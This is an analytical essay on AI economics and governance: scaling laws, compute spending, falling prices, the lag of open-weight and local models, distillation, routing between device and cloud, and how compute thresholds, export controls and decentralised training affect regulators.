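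Hoffmann's team fitted the formula only to models of up to about 16 billion parameters. It covers learning from existing text, not reinforcement learning. It also assumes that developers can find enough text, and the team estimated that a model with 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion tokens.

Developers still rely on such curves. Microsoft AI tests each proposed change to a model's design on a "ladder" of increasingly large models and looks for gains that persist as the models grow. It reports that the benefit of a new design or dataset often shrinks with scale. A developer that can afford only small experiments may therefore choose ideas that fail in a large run.

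### Why a small gain can be worth a lot

Loss is an average per token, so small differences compound over a long text. Under the formula, the model with ten times Chinchilla's computation gives the correct next token about 5% more probability on average, which makes a 100-token passage about 200 times as probable.

Customers pay for finished work, where small errors also add up. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it.

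| Errors per step | Chance of finishing the task |
|---|---|
| 4% | 2% |
| 2% | 13% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 0.5% | 61% |
| 0.25% | 78% |

Cutting the error rate from 4% to 2% adds 11 percentage points to the chance of success. Cutting it from 1% to 0.5% adds 24 points, even though the improvement per step is much smaller. The gain shrinks again once most tasks succeed. Real agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools) can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so their curve will look different. Nobody has a reliable formula for converting loss into errors per step. The example shows only that diminishing returns in loss are compatible with rising returns in value.

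In Christensen's theory, customers stop paying for better performance once a product exceeds their needs. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it sets for employees. One research organisation is a small sample, but for this kind of work the best models have not yet exceeded customers' needs.

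Revenue growth also suggests that AI development still rewards size. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to a reported $65 billion by the end of July 2026. Larger training runs can't explain all of this growth, since better training methods and products also attract customers.

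### A fixed cost shared by every user

Training an AI model produces a file of numbers that a company can copy for almost nothing. In that respect, training resembles designing a microprocessor, where the cost per chip depends on how many chips the company sells.

Suppose two companies each spend $1 billion to train equally good models, and each answer costs 1 cent to generate. If the first company sells a trillion answers, training adds a tenth of a cent to each, for a total of 1.1 cents. If the second sells 10 billion, training adds 10 cents, for a total of 11 cents. The second company has to charge ten times as much, lose money or train a cheaper model.

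This is the closest thing AI has to Grosch's law. If ten companies each train a model like Chinchilla, each gets a model with a loss of 1.974. If they pool their budgets instead, they can train one model with a loss of 1.921 and give every company a copy. The improvement is small, but all ten companies get it without spending more.

Epoch AI, working from press reports, estimated that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing to develop models in 2025 and $2.7 billion to run them. The cost of running models grows with use, so AI companies don't have the very low running costs of ordinary software firms. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, described both training and inference as "a really big upfront cost", according to R&D World. Companies also have to pay for training again with each new generation of models.

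### What the leading companies spend

In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. Another Epoch AI article reports that OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. These totals cover training and inference.

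So far Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than its computing bill. It took in $17 billion in the third quarter, twelve times as much as a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Computing and infrastructure used up almost 60 cents of every dollar, according to Epoch AI.

In the same quarter, Anthropic had operating expenses of $17.5 billion and lost $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. It blamed the loss mainly on computing bought under short-term contracts, which costs significantly more than computing under multi-year deals. It also had $2 billion in charges for a charity programme. Without those charges and share-based pay, it made a profit of 15% of revenue, down from 19%.

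Anthropic is trying to replace the short-term contracts with long-term ones. It has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Long-term contracts give large buyers a further advantage, because a data-centre builder will want a customer that can still pay in ten years. They also increase Anthropic's risk, because it must pay even if cheaper rivals take its customers.

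### Yesterday's performance gets cheap

Those rivals benefit from rapidly falling prices. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) calculated what it cost to run models on three tests: difficult science questions, competition mathematics and repairs to real software. For each model, they multiplied the number of tokens it used by the lowest market price, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They kept only the models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

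Among these, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold annual fall to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition. On the science questions, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. The software result is based on just 21 data points.

Over the same period, the cost of running the best model available rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Customers who are satisfied with last year's performance pay much less each year, while those who always want the best model pay more, because frontier models have grown and write out longer reasoning before they answer. When the cost of the science test was held constant, scores improved only about half as fast, so much of the progress at the frontier came from using more computation for each answer.

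Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out that falling prices have not lowered total spending, because use has grown faster. But falling prices limit how long a developer can charge a high price for a model. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, and Nolan suggests that competition may be part of the reason.

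### How far behind are open-weight models?

Anyone with suitable hardware can host an open-weight model, which limits what a company can charge for a closed model of similar quality. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. For example, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5, and the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap.

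Open-weight models lag by roughly eight to ten months on private tests, whose questions developers can't easily find and train on, compared with four to six months on public tests. Some open-weight developers may have trained on public test questions, either deliberately or because the questions had leaked into their data. The private figure may overstate the lag, because testers often use outside companies to run open-weight models, and a badly configured server can lower a score.

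A four-month lag matters commercially. At the rate Gundlach and colleagues measured, the price of a given level of performance falls by roughly 40% to 55% in four months, and by 70% to 80% in nine. The leader has to earn back most of its training cost before prices fall that far, or keep customers who want something newer.

The leading open-weight models are still large, however. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and DeepSeek-V3.2 took 4.2 × 10²⁴. Kimi K2.5 therefore took 12 times as much computation as Covenant-72B, which was trained over the internet. About 1,700 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would need 100 days to train Kimi K2.5. Microsoft AI used about 8,000 newer GPUs to train MAI-Thinking-1, which has a trillion parameters in total and took a similar amount of computation, about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

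Followers do need much less compute than leaders. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's index, less than 2 points below OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out almost six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, 11 times as much as Kimi K2.5, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Catching up with a six-month-old model may therefore take a tenth of the compute, but it still requires a large cluster under one company's control.

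Keeping up also takes money. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, China's six leading AI firms, which include several of the main open-weight developers, earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. If the cost of keeping up grows threefold or fourfold a year, some of these firms may struggle to pay it.

### Distillation

One way to catch up cheaply is distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, on the output of a more capable one, the teacher. It usually goes as follows:

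1. The developer collects questions and tasks of the kind the student should learn.
2. The teacher answers them, often with its reasoning written out.
3. The developer throws out bad answers, for example by running any code the teacher wrote.
4. The student trains on the remaining answers in the ordinary way, by learning to predict each token.

A developer that has the teacher's weights can go further and use its probabilities. After "She poured the tea into a", a teacher might give "cup" 70%, "mug" 20% and "pot" 5%. A sentence from a book contains only one of these words, so it says nothing about how likely the others were. The student instead minimises

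−Σ *p*(token) × log *q*(token)

where *p* is the teacher's probability for each possible token and *q* is the student's. This sum is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. Outsiders who only have access to a hosted service usually get the text without the full probabilities, so they have to learn from answers alone.

Distillation takes little computation because the teacher model has already done the most computationally intensive learning. It can't replace large training runs, because students would soon have nothing new to copy if no company trained a better teacher. A student can surpass its teacher through reinforcement learning, especially in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers, but this takes more computation.

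Microsoft AI avoided using other companies' models as teachers. It argues that a model learns abilities faster by imitating another model, but ends up harder to steer and less robust in long reinforcement-learning runs. Microsoft can afford to train from scratch, and developers that can't will find the argument less persuasive.

### One large model or many small ones?

Some small models now score close to much larger ones, which makes it a serious question whether AI development still rewards size. In February 2026 Alibaba released two Qwen 3.5 models, one with 397 billion parameters (17 billion active for each token) and one with 35 billion (3 billion active). On Epoch AI's index the larger model scored 146.1 and the smaller one 144.9, a difference well within the margin of error. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026, scored 148.7, close to the 150.0 of the full-sized GPT-5 from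 seven months earlier, but the full-sized GPT-5.4 had by then reached 156.1.

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak et al., 2025) argues that agents should mostly use small models. A typical agent sends every request to one large general-purpose model in a data centre, although most requests are fairly simple, such as pulling a date out of an email or filling in a form for another program. The paper also outlines a procedure for moving agents to small models. A survey published a few months later, *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), also recommends small models by default and large ones only for the hardest cases, such as reasoning over many steps, making decisions that affect safety or combining information from very long documents.

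Sending easy requests to a smaller model can save a lot of money. Suppose a job takes 100 requests, 90 of them easy, and each request costs 10 cents with a large model and 1 cent with a small one. Using the large model for every request costs $10. Using the small model for the easy ones reduces the total to $1.90.

The case for small models is strongest where software can check each result, and weak where a wrong answer looks just like a right one. If the small model fails on 2% of the easy requests and the failures go undetected, only 16% of jobs will get through all 90 without an error. If the agent detects the failures and passes them to the large model, the errors disappear and the job costs $2.08 on average.

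Large models have other advantages. A company with twenty specialised models has to train, test and update all of them, and some may sit idle while others have a queue. A provider of one large model can keep its machines busy with requests from thousands of customers. Mixture-of-experts models also narrow the difference in running costs. MAI-Thinking-1, for example, uses about 3.5% of its trillion parameters for each token. Gundlach and colleagues found that open models without experts were the best value only at low scores on the science questions, while mixture-of-experts models were the best value at higher scores. They warn that the mixture-of-experts models were often newer, so the design may not fully explain the result.

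Microsoft AI moved in the opposite direction from Belcak's proposal, using specialisation during training to produce one general model. It trained three specialists from the same base model, one for science and mathematics, one for programming and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety, and then combined their abilities.

### Teams of copies

A developer can also divide a large job among many copies of one frontier model instead of many different small models. For example, the copies might together write a long mathematical proof in a form that a program can check line by line.

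The work suits a team because a long proof consists of many smaller statements. One agent can use a statement that another is still proving, so the two need little communication. The proof checker also rejects mistakes before they can spread to the rest of the project.

A checker helps weak models too, since they can keep trying until an attempt passes. The average cost of a success is the price of an attempt divided by its chance of success. Suppose a small model proves an easy statement one time in five at 1 cent an attempt, while a large one succeeds nine times in ten at 10 cents. The small model costs 5 cents per success and the large one about 11. On a hard statement, the small model might succeed once in a thousand attempts and the large one half the time, which would bring the cost per success to $10 for the small model and 20 cents for the large one. A team could save money by giving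 easy statements to the small model and hard ones to the large model.

So agent teams scale out the running of models without making the models smaller. The developer pays for the frontier model once, and each additional copy adds only the cost of the computing to run it. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the memory in AI chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions of agents on efficient open-weight models. The estimate covers the high-bandwidth memory in data-centre accelerators, so it excludes agents that phones and PCs could run.

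## Will AI run on people's own devices?

Running a model takes far less hardware than training one, so the comparison with the PC is most likely to hold for local inference. How much work moves to personal devices depends on what people want from AI, and on whether a machine with one user can compete with one that thousands share.

### The case for personal AI

PCs supplemented mainframes before replacing them in many offices. Ahn expects a similar division in AI, with each person's device adapting a centrally trained model to its owner. The device might fine-tune the model, training it a little further on the owner's data, or search the owner's files for material relevant to a question. Medical records and school reports could stay on the device. Ahn also expects more variety among models. If every investment firm relied on the same central model, one flaw could move the whole market, whereas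 firms that had adapted their own models would make different mistakes. It is uncertain how different those mistakes would be, because many of the models could be adapted from the same few originals.

In *Small, personalized language models as a meaningful step*, the computer scientist Raffel (2025) is more concerned with control. (The post is dated 2025 but discusses models from 2026.) The provider of a hosted service can withdraw a version that people depend on, and usually hides the model's reasoning and how it uses earlier conversations. People who download an open-weight model can keep and inspect it. Raffel would go further and build a "Colin model" that writes in his voice and knows his tastes. Anyone who wanted the model's help would have to work with him, which would make his labour more valuable as long as nobody could steal a copy.

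Privacy is the more familiar argument for local models, but *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) points out that a local model doesn't guarantee privacy by itself, because the software around it may keep logs or send usage data to its maker.

### How many questions can a small model answer?

*Intelligence per Watt*, a paper by researchers from Stanford University and the company Together AI, measures how far local models have come. The researchers gave about a million questions to more than 20 models, each using at most 20 billion parameters per token. About half were real prompts people had sent to ChatGPT. Most of the rest were reasoning problems in subjects such as physics and mathematics, and about 38,000 were exam questions. The hardware ranged from an Apple desktop with an M4 Max chip to NVIDIA's B200, a data-centre GPU.

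For the ChatGPT prompts, an AI judge compared each local model's answer with one from Qwen3-235B, a larger open-weight model, and a win or tie counted as a success. On the other questions, the local model had to match a reference answer. The table shows the best local model of each year. The power figures are calculated from the researchers' reported success rates and efficiencies.

| Year | Model | Hardware | Success rate | Power |
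|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral-8x7B | NVIDIA Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 293 watts |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | NVIDIA RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 271 watts |
| 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B | Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 171 watts |

"Intelligence per watt" is the success rate divided by the power. It rose 5.3-fold in two years, because the success rate rose 3.1-fold and the power fell by a factor of 1.7.

The researchers also give a higher figure, 88.7%, for the share of questions that at least one local model answered correctly. This overstates what a user could achieve, because nobody knows beforehand which model to ask. If 20 models guessed at random on an exam question with ten options, at least one would be right 88% of the time.

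The chat results are also hard to interpret. GPT-5 won or tied against Qwen3-235B on 81.9% of the prompts, while GPT-OSS-120B, which fits on an expensive laptop, did so on 89.2%. This may mean that everyday chat no longer benefits from a stronger model, which would support the case for local inference, or that the judge couldn't recognise the better answers. Harder questions show clearer differences between the models. In architecture and engineering, at least one local model succeeded on 99% of the chat prompts but only 41% of the reasoning problems.

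All these questions were single-turn (one question and one answer) and left out long conversations, long documents and agents that use tools. The researchers also ran 245 agent tasks as a check. On command-line tasks, the open-weight model MiniMax-M2.5 succeeded 37.5% of the time on the Apple machine and 39.7% on a server with eight GPUs. Compressing the model to fit a personal computer therefore lowered its success rate only slightly, but the check included no closed frontier model, so it doesn't show how far the local agent was behind one.

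### Which hardware was more efficient?

Data-centre chips used less energy. When both chips ran the same models one question at a time, the B200 delivered 1.4 times as much accuracy per watt as the M4 Max and 1.6 to 2.3 times as much per joule. A more specialised data-centre chip, SambaNova's SN40L, delivered 6.5 to 7.4 times as much per joule.

Watts measure how fast a chip uses energy, and joules measure how much it uses in total. A chip that draws half the power but takes four times as long uses twice the energy, yet does better per watt. On the agent tasks, the Apple machine did better than the eight-GPU server per watt but worse per joule, because it took about 11 times as long. Power matters when a phone must not overheat, and total energy matters for the electricity bill.

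An iPhone 16 Pro running a 4-billion-parameter model got about seven times the accuracy per watt of the M4 Max and about twice the accuracy per joule. But it took 37 seconds to answer an average question, compared with 3.5 for the M4 Max. Its 8 gigabytes of memory are also too little for most of the models that did well in the study.

### How far behind are local models?

In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on one gaming GPU costing under $2,500 matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% on a test of difficult science questions in July 2025, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 had scored the previous December. Epoch AI warned that developers often tune small models for particular tests, so the lag in real use might be longer.

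Newer scores suggest that the lag has shortened, at least on tests. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best open-weight model that would run at a usable speed on the most expensive MacBook Pro. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, the score rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026, while the laptop's maximum memory stayed at 128 gigabytes. The article describes this as intelligence doubling every 10.7 months and compares it with Moore's law, but the comparison has little meaning because a score of 40 doesn't mean twice the ability of a score of 20.

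By August 2026, according to Tunguz's post *birds dont fly like planes neither does ai*, Qwen3.8-27B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, scored 52 on the same index. That was one point higher than GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 753 billion parameters. *How far behind is open-source AI?* rates GLM-5.2 as equal to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which came out in March, so by this measure laptop models were about five months behind closed ones.

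The measure overstates what laptops can do in two ways. Artificial Analysis tests the full version of each model, and compressing a model to fit a laptop typically lowers its score by one to three points. Small models also hold less knowledge, so they generate more reasoning to reach an answer, as Tunguz notes. At 40 tokens per second, a laptop takes over four minutes to produce 10,000 tokens of reasoning.

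Estimates of how far models on personal devices lag behind the frontier range from months to years, and they can all be right because they describe different hardware. In *Pocket Power*, Tunguz (2026) puts the lag at three to four months for laptops but 23 months for phones. The phone figure comes from Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model that matched GPT-4o, which was released in May 2024. The best open-weight models are too large for personal hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). At 4 bits per parameter, it takes up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of eleven of those laptops.

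### The task changes the answer

Local models do best on narrow, repetitive work. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* tested models on finding relationships in text, such as which person works for which company. A model with 3 billion parameters, tuned for the task, rivalled frontier models and took about 45 milliseconds per passage on a gaming GPU. The frontier models were not tuned for the task and saw no worked examples, but the comparison is still relevant to a company that needs only this task.

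Laptop models can improve quickly at programming. *LLMs running on my laptop can drive coding agents now* (2026) reports a small coding test on which every laptop model scored zero in late 2025. Four months later, two new laptop models scored 90%, within the range of the hosted models in the test.

*Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (November 2026) reports a very different result on a harder test, in which agents had to build working simulations of electrical circuits. A hosted model, GPT-6.1 Sol, succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, while the local model succeeded in 1 of 48. The local model could use up its whole token budget before it wrote anything, although that budget was more than twice what the hosted model needed. Doubling the budget would therefore have helped much less than using a better model.

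*Beyond Scaling* (2026) argues that personal agents rarely need such ability. It says most of their work is calling other programs, arranging appointments and summarising documents, which small models can already do. The paper concedes that small models lag substantially in open-ended science, vaguely specified programming and tasks that require broad knowledge. For open-weight models of all sizes, the lag behind the frontier also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at four months overall but six to seven in cybersecurity.

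The disagreement is largely about whether to measure demand in requests or in tokens. *Intelligence per Watt* cites a study of ChatGPT use, which found that 77% of queries were for practical guidance, information or writing. Local models handle many of these well. But suppose 80 out of 100 requests are simple questions that need 500 tokens each, and the other 20 are agent tasks that need 100,000 each. A local model that answered all the simple questions would handle 80% of the requests but about 2% of the tokens.

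### Why sharing a chip is cheaper

To produce a token, a chip has to read all the model's active weights from memory. Reading them usually takes much longer than the arithmetic, and a data centre can use each read to serve many users at once.

A model with 30 billion parameters takes up 15 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. Suppose it uses all its parameters for every token and runs on a $2,500 gaming GPU that can read 1,500 gigabytes per second and do the arithmetic for one token in 0.2 milliseconds.

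1. With one user, the GPU takes 10 milliseconds to read the weights, so it produces 100 tokens per second. Its arithmetic circuits are busy only 2% of the time.
2. With 50 users, the GPU reads the weights once and uses them to compute the next token for everyone. The arithmetic takes 50 × 0.2 = 10 milliseconds and can overlap with the reading. Each user still gets 100 tokens per second, and the total is 5,000.
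3. With one user who needs it for 5% of the day, or 72 minutes, the GPU averages 5 tokens per second.

The table spreads the purchase price over three years and adds electricity at 500 watts and 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, excluding the power the GPU uses while idle.

| Use of the GPU | Tokens in three years | Purchase cost per million tokens | Electricity per million tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
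| One user, all day | 9.5 billion | $0.26 | $0.21 | $0.47 |
| 50 users, all day | 473 billion | $0.005 | $0.004 | $0.01 |
| One user, 5% of the day | 473 million | $5.28 | $0.21 | $5.49 |

A person who owns a GPU and uses it for 72 minutes a day pays more than 500 times as much per token as 50 users who share one and keep it busy.

Real data centres don't achieve quite that advantage. Each user's conversation also takes up memory, and the chip has to read it for every new token. For a model of this size, a conversation of 4,000 tokens might occupy a gigabyte, so 50 of them wouldn't fit on a gaming GPU. Data centres use chips with far more memory, but even those are sometimes idle. In the Stanford team's measurements, running 64 queries together on a B200 gave 11 to 20 times as much accuracy per joule as running one. With 64 queries, the B200 produced about 30 times as many correct answers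 per joule as the M4 Max did serving a single user. That comparison counts only the energy used by the chips and leaves out cooling.

A hosted service also has to pay for buildings and staff and make a profit. In August 2025 the market price for output from Qwen3-32B, a model of similar size, was 45 cents per million tokens. The occasional user in the example would pay about 12 times that. But someone who already owns the GPU for games pays only for electricity, which costs less than half the hosted price. The PC became common in the same way, because its owner had several uses for it and could justify buying it even if it often sat idle. The argument is weaker for a machine with 128 gigabytes of memory, which few people would buy except to run AI.

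One development that helps a single user is the mixture-of-experts design, which reads only some of a model's weights for each token. On an Apple M4 Max, GPT-OSS-120B, which uses this design, produces 40 to 60 tokens per second. An older 70-billion-parameter model that reads all its weights for each token produces 8 to 12.

A device can also use its idle arithmetic circuits to make several attempts at the same problem. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) found that a 7-billion-parameter model with eight parallel attempts did at least as well as a 32-billion-parameter model with one, while using less memory, time and energy. For a lone user, the extra attempts mostly use capacity that would otherwise sit idle, whereas in a data centre they would take capacity from other customers. They help most when a program can pick out the correct attempt, for example by testing code.

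### The return of the thin client

A thin client is a device, such as a mainframe terminal, that displays results while another machine does the computing. A thick client, such as a PC, does most of its own computing. *Thin Is In*, a 2026 Stratechery essay by Ben Thompson, argues that AI is bringing the thin client back.

Thompson argues that PCs needed their own processing power partly to run graphical programs that made them easier to use, whereas a chatbot needs only a text box and works about as well on a cheap phone as on an expensive laptop. An agent needs even less, since nobody has to watch it work. Interactive tasks moved to the PC because people needed a response within a fraction of a second, but someone waiting 20 minutes for an agent won't notice a tenth of a second of network delay.

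Memory is another obstacle, because a machine has to store the context as well as the model's weights. The context is everything the model is currently working with, such as the conversation so far and the files an agent has read. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that output slows by 30% to 50% beyond about 10,000 tokens of context, and that the larger models become only marginally usable beyond 64,000. An agent working on a big software project can easily exceed both limits.

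Memory has also become scarce. Manufacturers have shifted production towards the high-bandwidth memory used in data-centre accelerators, which raises the price of ordinary memory. Thompson quotes a Bloomberg report that Sony might delay its next PlayStation to 2028 or 2029 and that the phone maker Oppo had cut its shipment forecast by up to 20%. In October 2026, NVIDIA began selling a version of its DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI, with 64 gigabytes of memory instead of 128. It still cost $4,999 (Kampman, 2026, *Nvidia introduces 64GB DGX Spark to throw local AI fans a lifeline*). Thompson accepts that thick clients could return, but thinks people may have built their habits around the cloud by then.

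However, long-running agents would also make a personal machine more competitive with the cloud by keeping it busy. If the GPU in the example ran an agent all day, its cost would fall from $5.49 to 47 cents per million tokens, about the hosted price. The owner would still need a local model that could do the work.

Vivek Haldar's essay *The case against local LLMs* compares AI to utilities such as electricity, which factories generated for themselves before they joined the grid. Haldar thinks people give up their own equipment mainly to avoid maintaining it. For example, anyone can run an email server, but few want to install its security updates. Raffel concedes much of this. The owner of a local model has to work out which models fit the machine, how far to compress them and which program to run them with, while the user of a hosted service only has to type into a text box.

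Haldar also doubts that local models save money, citing a Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes of memory priced at $8,549. The same money would have bought 9.7 billion output tokens from Qwen3-235B at the August 2025 price of 88 cents per million. A machine producing 100 tokens per second would have to run continuously for three years to produce that many. This comparison leaves out charges for input tokens, which can be large for agents, and the Mac's resale value.

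### Dividing the work between device and data centre

The labour problem is easier to solve than the memory problem, because a manufacturer can choose the model and install it before selling the device, as Apple does. According to *Separating Intelligence from Inference*, the Apple Intelligence system decides whether to run a request on the device or on Apple's servers, which Apple calls Private Cloud Compute.

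NVIDIA is selling hardware for a similar division of work on Windows. Its RTX Spark laptops start at $2,399 (AiSeek, *NVIDIA RTX Spark laptops arrive with up to 128 GB*, 2026), though the cheapest probably have less than the maximum 128 GB of memory. Desktop versions followed in November 2026. NVIDIA's own *NVIDIA RTX Spark Compact Desktops Out Now* (Walker, 2026) says they can run models with 120 billion parameters and keep an agent working while the owner's laptop is elsewhere. NVIDIA's Switchyard software runs everyday agent tasks on the device and sends advanced reasoning to models in the cloud.

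Software that makes this choice is called a router. One kind tries a small model first and moves to a larger one if the answer looks doubtful. Another predicts from the question alone which model will be good enough. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* argues that both are limited because they consider only quality and cost. A hospital, for example, may need a rule that keeps patient records on its own machines even when a hosted model would give a better answer.

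The Stanford team simulated routing for 80.2 million queries, about a day's traffic. Four small models ran on Apple hardware, and Qwen3-235B ran on a data-centre GPU that handled 16 queries at a time. A router that chose correctly 80% of the time cut energy use by 64% and cost by 59% compared with sending every query to the large model. The team assumed that every misrouted query went to the large model, so answers got no worse, but in practice a small model's confident mistake might go unnoticed.

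Most of the saving came from using smaller models, as the researchers acknowledge, so it is weak evidence for moving them onto personal devices. A company that ran the same small models in its data centre, with many users sharing each chip, could save even more energy. The cost figure left out the price of the Apple computers because it used market prices for hosted models.

### Where queries run now

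*Intelligence per Watt* states that frontier models in the cloud handle most queries, but gives no figure for the local share. Local use would be hard to count in full because a local model has no operator to report it. Even software that runs on the user's own computer may use a model in the cloud. Thompson notes that this is the case for most users of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent.

A shortage of data-centre capacity could lead people to run more AI on their own devices. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. If hosted services raise prices or limit use, a slower model at home becomes more attractive. But the data centres built to meet that demand also need memory chips, which makes home machines more expensive.

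## What would smaller systems change for regulators?

Governments regulate frontier AI partly through its hardware, because a large data centre is much easier to find and control than a piece of software. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, attribute this to four properties:

- Outsiders can detect large clusters. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts and needs a big building with industrial cooling.
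- Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Nobody can do that to a published algorithm or a file of weights that other people have copied.
- Regulators can count chips and look up their speed, which tells them roughly how large a training run the owner could do.
- Few companies supply the chips. When the paper came out, NVIDIA had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs, TSMC in Taiwan manufactured most of the world's advanced AI chips, and TSMC depended on machines that only ASML makes.

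Controls on these chips can also leave ordinary computers unaffected. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

However, a regulator who finds a data centre still needs the company's records to know which models the company is training there.

### Rules that rely on concentration

Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Developers of open-source models above the threshold have the same duties. These rules have applied since August 2025, and the Commission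 has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can now evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

Training computation is a convenient test because a developer can calculate it before the model exists. But a fixed threshold covers more models every year. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but that it had not committed to doing so. The Commission says the threshold is under review.

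Raising the threshold would leave more of the capable models below it. Kimi K2.5, which scored almost as high as GPT-5, already falls under the current threshold. The Commission can designate such a model as a systemic risk, but it needs other evidence, such as test results or the number of users.

A training run at the threshold has also become hard to detect from outside. Based on the figures for Rubin, NVIDIA's current GPU, about 200 of them could do 10²⁵ FLOP in three months. They would fit in three racks and draw about half a megawatt. As Sastry and colleagues expected, any given level of capability needs less hardware each year, while the most capable models need more. Regulators can therefore track the frontier by monitoring large sites, but they can't track everyone who reaches last year's frontier this way.

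Some dangerous models may never need a large site. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10²³ FLOP to train. For this reason a 2023 US executive order set its reporting threshold at 10²³ operations for models trained on biological sequences, compared with 10²⁶ for other models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The United States still controls chip exports, and a rule in force since November 19, 2026 also covers computing that customers rent remotely. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence for advanced chips that will go into data centres providing "significant" computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Officials also fear that chips sold to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand could end up elsewhere, so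 exporters need licences for those sales too, unless the buyer is US-based and qualifies for an exception.

The controls have not become stricter in every respect. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the official in charge of the controls pressed staff to speed up approval of Chinese purchases of the H200, an older NVIDIA GPU.

### One company with many sites

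In policy discussions, "distributed" and "decentralised" training often mean the same thing. The workshop paper *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) proposes distinguishing them. It uses "distributed" for training by one organisation across multiple sites, and "decentralised" for training on hardware contributed by a community, with no central organisation coordinating the run. Under these definitions, a regulator has a company to deal with only when the training is distributed.

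Multi-site training changes little for regulators. In March 2025 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that only about a dozen companies owned enough data-centre capacity to train a frontier model, even by spreading the work over several sites. A government could track those companies' chip purchases wherever they installed the chips. Cloud providers would know if a customer rented that much computing, and laying fibre between sites would require construction that is hard to hide.

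Events since then support this view. Microsoft itself publicised its Fairwater network, and Epoch AI was able to estimate the Atlanta site's power from satellite images. Even in the 10-gigawatt design with 23 sites, the average site would draw more than 400 megawatts.

Kryś and colleagues are more worried about a developer that divides a training run among several cloud providers, so that no provider sees enough of it to raise an alarm. They call this "compute structuring", and training methods that need less communication make it easier. They recommend better identity checks on large customers, more monitoring of workloads and research into chips that can help detect it. None of this works well unless providers share information. Kryś and colleagues judged progress on such checks too slow.

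### Many owners and no company

A fully decentralised training run would be harder to regulate. The participants' machines would hand out tasks, check one another's work and merge the updates themselves, and the run would continue even if one of them left. A regulator would have no large site to inspect and no company to fine, and nobody could stop the run on request. It would also be unclear who should notify the European Commission.

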